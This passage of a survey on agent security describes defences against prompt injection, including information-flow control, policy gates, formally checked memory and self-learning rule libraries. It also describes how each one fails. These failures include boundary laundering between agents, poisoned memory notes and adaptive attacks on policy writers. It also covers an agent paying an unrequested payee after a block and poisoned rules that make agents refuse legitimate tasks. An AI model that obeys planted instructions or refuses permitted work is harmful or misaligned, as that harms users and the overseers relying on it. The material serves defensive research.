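|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
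| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack even with an ordinary planner. Hiding untrusted text without the checks still let 21 attacks through, because the planner could reveal a variable's contents. In this experiment, the security came from enforcing constraints outside the model, and the hidden variables mainly let the agent do more of its work. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

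The zeros in the table mean only that no attack broke the policy. Costa and colleagues excluded some cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks, including actions that the policy permitted and changes to text that did not affect the agent's actions. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where attacks will appear. The version they tested did not restrict the reading model's answers to "true" or "false", so the results provide little evidence of how well that feature works.

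FIDES controls direct flows of information, but the agent's choice and order of tool calls may still reveal information to an observer. If the agent emails the legal team only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees that an email went out can guess that the file mentions one. Costa and colleagues decided that blocking these indirect leaks too would make the agent too restricted to be useful.

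### Several agents working together

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent that takes instructions from a person. When one agent delegates work to another, the second treats the first as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can break the guarantee even if every agent runs CaMeL.

Their system had an agent that queried a database of job applicants, an agent that sent messages, and an orchestrator that directed both. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The planted instruction never reached the planners of the orchestrator and the database agent. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, which carried the planted instruction, into a request to the messaging agent that began "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The messaging agent's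 planner treated all of this text as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They prove it can happen in any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool, if agents can use one tool's output in their next call.

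Multi-CaMeL splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so a summary based on that output must be passed as a variable, along with its labels.

To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents did so through boundary laundering. The attacks came from the benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defence, so they were not a hard test for the newest models. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by 3.2 points more than separate CaMeL agents did.

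### When the planner reads memory

Long-term memory can make untrusted text appear trusted in the same way, when an agent stores the text and reads it back later. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither the Dual LLM pattern nor information-flow control solves this problem. Their benchmark, *Trojan Hippo Bench*, is based on the dormant email attack that Piet and colleagues studied. Lin and colleagues classify CaMeL and FIDES as defences that work when an agent acts, not when it stores or retrieves a memory.

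Suppose the office assistant runs CaMeL but loads its notes, including the false one about Northgate Legal, into the planner's input. The employee asks it to send the contract to Dana at Northgate, and the planner writes her address into the program. CaMeL treats text in the program as coming from the user, so it labels the address as trusted. A policy that checks only whether the address came from a trusted source would allow the email. A planted procedure could do more damage. For example, a note saying that all invoices must go to an outside "audit" mailbox could lead the planner to add a step to the program, which is the kind of control-flow attack CaMeL is meant to prevent.

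The program could instead retrieve memories as data, so that the planner never reads them. This would work for a fact that fills in an argument, such as Dana's address, which would then carry an untrusted label. But the planner has to read any note that should change the plan, such as the employee's own instruction that Priya must approve all drafts, so the system has to know which notes came from the employee.

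### Labels that outlast a session

A label can only help with this if it lasts as long as the memory does. Ouyang and Hou note that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, and their own system attaches the label to the memory entry instead. For agents that keep information in files, *Flowsh* (2026) stores each file's label in the file system, where it remains after the session ends. It also accepts labels from agents built on the Dual LLM pattern. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tracker that saves its record of untrusted data at the end of one session and reloads it in the next. Ouyang and Hou object that this record has no cryptographic protection, so an attacker who can write to the store could relabel a false note as trusted.

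Jiang and colleagues designed PerMIT for a protected planner with long-term memory. Text counts as trusted only if the user typed it or it was approved at a confirmation gate. When the planner retrieves a memory, it receives readable text if the entry is trusted, and otherwise a handle, which is a name that stands for text it cannot see. A separate reading model without tools searches the untrusted entries. If the planner tries to use one of them in a sensitive action, the gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and the user or another language model decides whether to approve it.

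Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design, and checked the proofs for a single user in the proof assistant Lean. Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value that the user approved for that tool. Untrusted memories also cannot influence the planner except through the gate:

same starting state, same user input, same displays and decisions at the gate → same behaviour by the planner

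This holds whatever the hidden memories contain, provided that any random choices are also the same.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on the Trojan Hippo attack with four models. No attack succeeded when a language model decided what to approve. But this was not a demanding test of the gate's judgement, because attacks succeeded in at most 10% of cases even when the gate approved everything. The researchers also did not search for attacks designed to deceive the gate. When each model judged its own requests, the agents scored 83% to 93% on average across seven kinds of ordinary task. The same models scored 47% to 67% with a searchable archive under the policy that blocks outgoing mail from any tainted session. Part of PerMIT's advantage probably comes from its more capable memory search.

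PerMIT would stop the assistant from using the Northgate note unnoticed, but the employee would still have to judge it. The gate would show Dana's address and the newsletter it came from, and a busy employee who believed the merger was real might approve it. The approval would also apply to later tasks, because PerMIT ties it to the exact value and the tool, not to the task or the other arguments. If the employee approved the address so the assistant could send Dana a harmless greeting, the assistant could later email her the contract without asking again.

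PerMIT can let users share their approvals to reduce the number of these decisions. Once enough people have approved an entry for a tool, everyone else can use it without confirming it. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut each person's approvals by 38%. In the simulations, the risk also rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. A well-written false announcement could easily cause this, because it gives every reviewer the same plausible reason to approve.

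## Constraints compiled into checks on tool calls

CaMeL needs a planner that never reads outside text, and FIDES needs a label on every piece of data. A simpler kind of policy gate checks only the tool call the agent proposes, so a developer can place it between an existing agent and its tools. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a gate and had a language model write most of its rules.

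### A rule about a tool and its arguments

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the calls' arguments. A condition can compare a number with a limit, look for a value in a list, or match text against a pattern. The rule also determines whether, after blocking a call, the software stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

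The office assistant's constraint about company addresses could look like this:

```
forbid send_email
  when { not (to match "^[^@]+@company\.example$") }
  fallback return "Only company addresses are allowed."
```

The pattern matches any name before the @ sign, followed by the company's domain. The final `$` requires the address to end there. Without it, the pattern would also match `dana@company.example.attacker.example`, an address on a domain the attacker controls.

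The assistant also needs rules that allow the tools for its current task. Suppose the employee says, "Send people the documents they ask for in this morning's mail." The request names no recipients, so the rule for this task might be very broad:

```
allow send_email when { true }
```

When the agent proposes a call, the software collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules before the allow rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the matter, and if none applies, the software blocks the call. Here are three calls the assistant might propose:

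| Proposed email | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The draft contract to `priya@company.example` | Allowed | The address has the company's domain |
| The draft contract to `dana@northgate-legal.example` | Blocked | The address has another domain |
| The salary file to `all-staff@company.example` | Allowed | The address has the company's domain |

The third email is an in-policy attack. A stranger could trigger it with a message that poses as a request from the payroll office, and the gate would allow the email because it breaks no rule.

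If the employee had asked only for the draft contract to go to Priya, the rule could have been narrower, allowing only Priya's address and that one attachment, and the gate would have stopped the salary file. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about the permissions that web services use today. A permission to make transfers covers any transfer, even when the user's task implies only one, such as sending $100 to Bob.

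### Policies written by a model

Writing a new policy by hand for every request is impractical, so Progent has a language model write the rules for each task. The model works from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text. An organisation can put its own fixed rules, such as the rule about company addresses, in a higher layer, which the software checks first and the model's rules cannot override.

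A policy written at the start can be too narrow for requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", which CaMeL's planner could not handle either. Progent therefore lets the model revise the policy during the task:

1. After each tool call, the model decides whether the result could affect the policy. At this point it sees the call but not the result.
2. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
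3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions by fixed procedures, compares the new policy with the old one.
4. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, the software adopts it. If it allows even one additional call, it needs approval.

Writing A(P) for the set of calls that a policy P allows, the software adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

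The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion.

They tested several of these arrangements on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
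| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which outside text cannot influence. Accepting every update did better than allowing none, probably because 94% of the updates narrowed the policy or left its permissions unchanged. The zero in the last row depends on a careful reviewer who would never approve unrestricted payments or a malicious address. Shi and colleagues also left out two of the benchmark's attacks, which try to make a travel agent recommend a different hotel, because Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

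### Untrusted text in the policy

Updates let outside text change the constraint store. An attacker's email could cause the policy model to add a permission, and if the approver accepted it, the gate would enforce the attacker's rule from then on. The solver reliably detects that the permissions have grown, but it cannot determine whether the user's task requires the new one.

Narrowing a policy can also be unsafe. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model then restricts Slack messages to that name. If an attacker could forge the lookup result, the same step would restrict messages to a name the attacker chose. The solver would accept the change without anyone's approval because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one. The gate would then block messages to the correct recipient. The published tests do not include this attack.

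They include three adaptive attacks on the policy model, run with a setting that approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. Two used handwritten text that asked the model to loosen the policy, and the third used an automated search. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), who repeated the experiment in June 2026 with a much weaker model, report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that attack success stayed between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%.

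The agent and the policy writer both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The study combined the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's environments with every injection task, and the whole study was run three times. It left out the travel environment because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops there. The adaptive attack tried to get the policy model to permit the malicious action by presenting it as a routine step that somebody had already authorised.

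| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording, chosen to persuade the policy model, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The workspace figures don't measure Progent's protection, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defence. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

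This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a single handwritten attack is a much easier test than an extended search. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that uses the model's gradients or one that reaches its goal entirely through calls the policy already permits.

### Tampering with a permitted call

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark made up almost entirely of attacks of that last kind. It includes 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts a decision in the agent's existing task rather than giving it a new one. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false reason for refunding $1,074.99. The agent has to read this evidence and issue a refund, so neither step looks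 unusual.

For each case, the researchers wrote attacks with different kinds of false reason for the same harmful result. An attack could contain an order to issue the larger refund, an invented policy, a warning that a smaller refund will cause a chargeback, or a claim that the order record excludes a repair allowance. They ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models. The table shows averages for some of the defences they tested.

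| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing suspected injections (part of a defence called DRIFT) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely reduced the attacks and made the agent noticeably less useful. In a closer look at two of the models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents issued 116 harmful calls and Progent blocked eight. The list of permitted tools never blocked a harmful call, because the attacks used tools that the task needed. All eight blocks came from conditions on the calls' arguments.

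The refund case shows why such conditions rarely help. When the model writes the first policy, it does not know the correct amount, so it cannot put a limit in the rule. If it adds a limit later, it may take the number from the buyer's evidence instead of the order record. A rule that always took the limit from the order record would stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar check that accepts each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. In their tests, CaMeL's policies worked this way, which explains its low attack success rate and many of its failures to complete tasks.

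The defence of repeating the user's request in the model's input worked better here than the gate. The request specifies which source is authoritative, so repeating it restates the constraint under attack. However, these attacks were not adapted to that defence, which had failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

### From a written policy to working rules

Many organisations already have written policies, such as an airline's rules on changing a booking. A model can translate such a document into gate rules once, before the agent starts work, so that neither the user's request nor a stranger's email affects the rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, October 2026) presents a compiler that does this and checks the rules before using them.

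A person prepares a vocabulary of conditions that software can evaluate, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed". NOMOS splits the policy into clauses, and a language model matches each clause to a condition and a set of tools. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in most attempts. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights whenever the cabin is basic economy. When the agent calls a tool, a gate checks the rules using only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent cannot satisfy a condition by claiming that the user has approved something.

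Rules extracted by a model often fail in ways that a human reader would notice at once. A retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this clause into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Other rules made the agent ask for approval before looking up a flight, or depended on an argument that the tool did not have.

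NOMOS finds such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, without another model. It repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, and 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the policy. In a policy for a telecoms company, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. To catch such errors, NOMOS replays recorded conversations from an agent without a gate and counts how often each rule would have blocked a call in a conversation that ended well. The mistaken ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

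### Fewer violations, and some refused work

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The agent ran on Gemma-4-26B, a mid-sized open model. When the policy was only in the prompt, 66.3% of the agent's changes to airline records and 30.8% of its changes to retail records broke it. With the gate, these rates fell to 2.6% and 6.9%.

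The counts come from a separate set of handwritten rules, so the gate was not used to evaluate itself. But those rules cover 16 clauses of the airline policy and 11 of the retail policy, and the rates don't measure the rest. The rates also depend on how the requirement for the customer's consent is read. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the rates are only 36.8% and 13.6% without a gate, and 2.6% and 5.3% with one.

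The gate also cut the airline agent's changes from 353 to 116. The agent still completed more tasks, 47.6% compared with 39.2% without it, because many of the blocked changes would have spoiled the result. The gain on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the agent was significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in a row. In retail, task completion hardly changed.

The gate blocked some changes that the airline's policy allows. For example, the basic-economy rule stopped customers from upgrading their cabin on the same flights, although another clause of the policy permits this. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

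### Payments to known payees

AgentDojo comes without written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four environments. The banking policy allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's transaction history. Attacks on the banking agent succeeded 46.5% of the time without a gate, but with the gate, none of the 288 attacks sent money to the attacker or changed a password.

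However, in eight of the 288 cases (2.8%), the agent sent an unwanted payment to somebody else. Most of these came from an injection with instructions to pay the attacker and mention the account number of the user's recent dinner companion. After the gate blocked the payment to the attacker, the agent paid the companion instead, which the gate allowed because the companion was in the transaction history. Another rule was supposed to stop payments the user had not requested, but the software counted any payment to a known payee as requested.

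When the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, such payments occurred in 11 of 140 cases (7.9%) and totaled $41,250. The benchmark counts all these cases as failed attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the account holder would still have lost control of the money.

An attacker could also try to become a known payee by sending the victim a small unsolicited payment. This might put the attacker's account into the transaction history, which is part of the constraint store in this design even though nobody wrote it as a rule. The gate would then treat the account as a known payee. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so the results do not measure this risk. Yu and colleagues suggest that policies should check the direction and age of earlier payments, or require the user to confirm the payee.

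How much ordinary work the gate blocked depended on where the agent found its recipients. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking, from 75.0% to 70.0% in travel, from 87.5% to 65.0% in the workspace and from 90.5% to 14.3% on Slack. Slack tasks often involve a link or channel that the agent finds in messages. The rules allow only targets that the user has named, so they block such a link whether it came from a colleague or an attacker.

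Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks, with the same open model as agent and policy writer. Progent reduced attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks when there was no attack. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved two requests that asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the account. A policy derived from such a request cannot specify the recipient, whereas the written policy specified which recipients were acceptable. But for one of these bills, the account number appeared only in the bill, and NOMOS refused the real payment as well as the false one. Yu and colleagues' employer keeps NOMOS's code private, so other researchers can inspect the rules but cannot rerun the gate.

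### Rules that look at earlier events

A company may want to allow or block the same tool call depending on what happened before it. Sending a summary to a supplier may be fine if the agent has read only public documents, but dangerous if it has also read a stranger's email and a confidential file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, February 2026) introduced FORGE, a monitor that keeps a graph of events for such rules. The graph records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each event to the later ones it may have influenced.

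The rules use Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. In the office assistant's case, a rule against the salary email could read:

```
Tainted(e) :- OutsideText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

Deny(a) :- SendsEmail(a), ToAllStaff(a),
           Tainted(a), HasSalaryData(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is outside text or if it depends on a tainted event, however long the chain between them. The last rule blocks an email to all staff if outside text may have influenced it and it may contain salary data. It would stop the third email in the earlier table, which Progent's check on the address allowed. Similar rules would define which events contain salary data.

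FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on everything already in its history. This avoids missing a real influence but blocks some harmless work. For example, once the assistant had read outside mail in a session, the rule would stop it from sending the new pay scales to all staff, even if the employee really wanted them sent.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, both running in FORGE. One, from FIDES, blocks any action with consequences once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The other, their own provenance policy, checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the software repeated the user's request after each round of tool results.

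| Policy | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The more detailed policy allowed nearly twice as much work with about the same security, but the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without FORGE. The average run took 7.7 seconds instead of 5.9, mostly because a blocked agent tries again. The check itself usually takes less than a millisecond.

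Rules about earlier events can also enforce procedures. One policy, in a multi-agent system that looks for links between drugs and side effects, required agents to get a supervisor's approval before reading certain drug labels. When this requirement was only in the prompts, the agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 runs. In 15 runs with FORGE, they tried 40 times, and FORGE blocked every attempt. The agents could then get approval and try again, and they still reached the correct answer every time. On τ²-bench, translating the airline's policy into Datalog raised the average success rate of three commercial models from 74.7% to 81.5%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with the rules.

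### Writing the rules and finding the gaps

A constraint is easy to turn into a rule when it concerns something software can read directly, such as an address, an amount, an order's status or the sequence of two events. Constraints on the quality of what the agent says are harder. For example, the airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer says "yes". Software can look for the "yes", but the handwritten rules that Yu and colleagues used to count violations did not check whether the agent had described the change properly. None of these gates is designed to control what the agent tells the user, so a false summary gets through unless the deployment also treats messages as actions to be checked.

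Progent's model writes a policy for each request, which suits unpredictable work but leaves little time to review the policy. NOMOS and FORGE fix the policy in advance, so an organisation can examine and test it. A smaller model may be good enough to compile the rules. In the airline tests, the agent completed 47.6% of tasks with rules compiled by Gemma, 46.4% with rules compiled by a leading commercial model and 42.8% with handwritten rules. These differences are small for a test with 50 tasks, and all three sets of rules depended on conditions that a person had prepared.

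Palumbo and colleagues point out that a language model's translation is not guaranteed to be correct. They recommend checking that each requirement in the original document has at least one rule, and that each rule has a basis in the text. Datalog also lets software look for rules that contradict or duplicate each other.

The effect of a missing rule depends on the policy's default. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so a missing permission blocks legitimate calls, and the employee will probably notice. If the policy is a list of prohibitions, a missing rule lets the call through with no warning. NOMOS found candidate rules in only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the 12 in the retail policy. About half of the remaining retail violations came from two clauses it had never encoded.

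A rule can also have no effect. In an early version of the Slack policy, one rule checked an argument called `recipient`, but several of the tools it was supposed to guard had no such argument, so the condition was never true for them. 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through those tools. Once the compiler could detect this fault and replace the condition with a broader one, no attacks succeeded. But the broader condition also blocked useful work that the faulty rule had let through, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

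### Policy engines in products

Companies have long used policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar, to control access to their services. These engines normally grant or deny access based on who is asking, which groups that person belongs to and what the resource is. Palumbo and colleagues argue that agents need more, because permission may also depend on which text led to the request and which approvals came before it.

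Agent developers have begun to offer simpler permissions of this type. Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents*, from May 2026, describes how to limit what an agent can do with web services through the company's tool Latchkey. In its example, an agent that sorts a user's inbox should be able to list and read messages but not delete or answer them. This would block a class of attacks on an agent that only needs to read mail. The office assistant would benefit less because its job includes sending mail.

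Developers can also add the research gates to existing commercial software. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents, and attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both. Palumbo and colleagues attached FORGE to Copilot Chat in VS Code and prevented the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered its latest edits. These experiments show that the method works with commercial agents, but they don't show whether many companies use it. Claude Code, in its default auto mode, leaves many permission decisions to a second language model instead.

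The way these systems are installed can also leave gaps. Progent can run as a separate proxy that users add without changing the agent, but the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent. FORGE covers only the routes to the outside world that its developers have connected to it, so code that opens its own network connection can bypass the rules. Both gaps violate Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

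## A defence that learns its own constraints

The rules in Progent and NOMOS come from the user's request or a company's written policy. A defence can also write rules based on the attacks that get through, so that it keeps up as attackers change their methods. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, SED. Because SED learns from attacks, an attacker has some influence over what it learns.

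### From an attack to a rule

SED runs in a loop around an agent whose weights never change:

1. Before each task, the software searches a library for the rules most similar to the user's request. It adds up to three of them to the system prompt, along with any broader rules that cover them.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the whole episode, including the tool results, and decides whether the agent did something harmful.
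4. If so, the software stores a record of the episode, and a further model call, the synthesizer, writes up to three general rules from it.
5. Another model call files each new rule. It can merge duplicates or write a broader rule that covers several related ones.

Each rule has a scope, a list of signs to look for and a list of responses. One rule in the published library came from a jailbreak in which the user told the model to enter an unrestricted "Developer Mode". Under this rule, the model should refuse the role-play but still help with any harmless task inside it.

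The library is outside the model, but SED copies the rules into the model's input and relies on the model to apply them, so it is not a policy gate. The rules also have to be general, because a rule about one attacker's address would be useless against the next attacker.

Le and colleagues started each benchmark with an empty library. The table shows results for an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo are automated jailbreaks that revise their prompts in response to the defended agent's answers.

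| Test | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SED | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 49.0% | 0.4% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| AgentDyn | 33.0% | 0.5% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 7.8% | – | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 17.8% | – | – |

The best of four other defences allowed 3.7% of AgentDojo attacks and 35% of X-Teaming attacks. SED therefore resists jailbreaks that adapt to it well. The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence because its injections were static.

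### One successful injection

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested whether an attacker could make SED learn a rule that is too broad. They used AgentDojo's Slack environment and an agent running Nemotron, an open model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash served as SED's judge and synthesizer.

Noor and Jiang also changed how SED chooses the episodes it learns from. The released code for AgentDojo selects them using the benchmark's own record of whether an attack succeeded, which a company would not have. They used the judge's decisions instead. Le and colleagues describe the judge as working without the benchmark's labels, so it is unclear whether their AgentDojo results depended on the benchmark's record.

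The attacker hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly labelled the episode harmful. Under a good rule, the agent would have ignored membership changes requested in untrusted content, but the synthesizer often wrote a rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

Noor and Jiang then froze the library and gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people. They repeated the experiment ten times. With a library built from one ordinary injection, the agent completed all 50 tasks. When the library also included the membership episode, it completed 18 of the 50. It still completed all four unrelated tasks in every run.

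The poisoned library still blocked the original attack in all 60 trials. Without a library, the attack had succeeded in all six trials. The attacker therefore gains no further access, but the poisoning reduces availability because authorised people can no longer use part of the system.

Suppose a stranger's email gets the office assistant to share one folder with an outsider. SED learns that sharing folders is dangerous, so the assistant refuses when the employee asks it to share one with a new colleague. If this happens often enough, the company might turn SED off, which would help the attacker more than the original email did.

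One poisoned episode was enough, and further ones did not broaden the rule. The rule stayed in the library during later harmless work. The agent's success rate on the legitimate tasks recovered to 60–65%, but it still had trouble adding several people at once.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A second set of ten runs gave a success rate of 52% instead of 36%. The five tasks in each run also shared one library, so the 50 results are less informative than 50 independent trials. The more reliable finding is that the agent refused at least one legitimate task in every poisoned run and in none of the clean ones.

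### Refusal as the attacker's goal

Long before language models, some network defences generated their own signatures, which are patterns for filtering out new computer worms. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could manipulate such a system into denying service to the network it was protecting.

Language models' safeguards have a similar weakness. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short strings that would make a safety filter reject harmless requests. A string of about 30 characters, inserted into a user's prompt template, made the filter Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of the user's prompts. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted requests for bomb-making instructions in the documents that a model searches for answers. When the search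 returned one of these requests, the model often refused to answer the user's unrelated question.

Both attacks work only while the planted text is present, whereas SED's rule, like a poisoned memory, outlasts the text that caused it.

An attacker can also mislead an ordinary agent that learns from experience, without telling it anything false. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual problems with correct solutions, and warned of disaster if anyone solved them differently. The agents turned these solutions into general rules and applied them where they did not work. For one agent running GPT-4o, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 91% to 40%. A fact-checker would have found no error in the solutions, just as SED's judge made no error about the membership attack. In both cases, the model drew a faulty general rule from a real example.

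### Five attacks that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly:

- They tried to get the attacker's instructions copied into a stored rule, but the synthesizer wrote a defensive rule instead.
- They added other memories to crowd out a useful rule. SED still retrieved it, because it selects rules by relevance and not by age.
- They introduced related rules in the hope that SED would combine them into an unsafe one. It kept or strengthened the protection.
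- They put false reports of harmful actions, such as fake audit logs, in tool results. The judge was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They divided a harmful act into steps that each looked harmless. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

The false reports matter most because they could have let an attacker poison SED without first getting the agent to do anything harmful. These results are encouraging, but the two tests are small, with ten cases and three cases, and Noor and Jiang don't report an automated search for better attacks.

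### Agents that resist the first injection

SED learns from harmful episodes, so it can learn nothing when the agent ignores the planted instruction. Noor and Jiang therefore tested which undefended models followed two injected instructions, one to add a Slack user and the other to add a payee at a bank. Nemotron followed them in 15 of 16 trials and gpt-oss-120b in 13 of 16. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never did. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts in a separate banking test, but the paper reports no Slack figure for it.

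The attack also caused over-refusal in gpt-oss-120b, though less consistently, because the synthesizer sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

A model that resists these two injections may still obey others. When Le and colleagues tested an undefended Kimi K3 in an environment for managing customer records, it carried out planted instructions in 41% of cases. An attacker needs only one such success to give SED a harmful episode. Models that often obey injections also most need a defence like SED.

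### False alarms

The same damage can happen without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge sometimes labelled legitimate work as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access to it. SED can then write a rule against that work. They did not measure how often this happens, but false alarms did not affect the five main tasks in the clean runs.

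Le and colleagues had seen something similar on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. Some of the harmless tasks include a step that looks suspicious on its own, such as paying an investigator through a site on the anonymous Tor network. The judge marked these tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar harmless tasks. Even a fixed library learned only from the harmful tasks raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 5.1%.

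### Teaching the exception with the rule

One repair is to show the synthesizer what it should still allow. The idea comes from *Membrane*, in which Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that screens requests before an agent receives them. Each entry in the guard's contrastive safety memory pairs the conditions for blocking an attack with those for allowing a similar harmless request. For example, an entry that blocks the use of fictional stories to obtain weapons instructions would also allow brainstorming safety measures.

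Choi and colleagues tested this pairing by removing it. On AgentHarm, Membrane refused 6.3% of harmless tasks with both sets of conditions and 20.5% without them. But it also let through more attacks with them (25.9% compared with 19.4%), so the pairing makes Membrane much more useful but somewhat less secure.

They also tried to poison Membrane's memory. When attackers controlled the feedback it learns from and poisoned a fifth of the entries, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When attackers wrote entries directly into the memory, refusals rose to 32.1%. In separate tests aimed at getting harmful requests through, the attack success rate never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for a clean memory. As with SED, over-refusal was easier to cause than a bypass. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight during retrieval brought refusals back to 10.8%.

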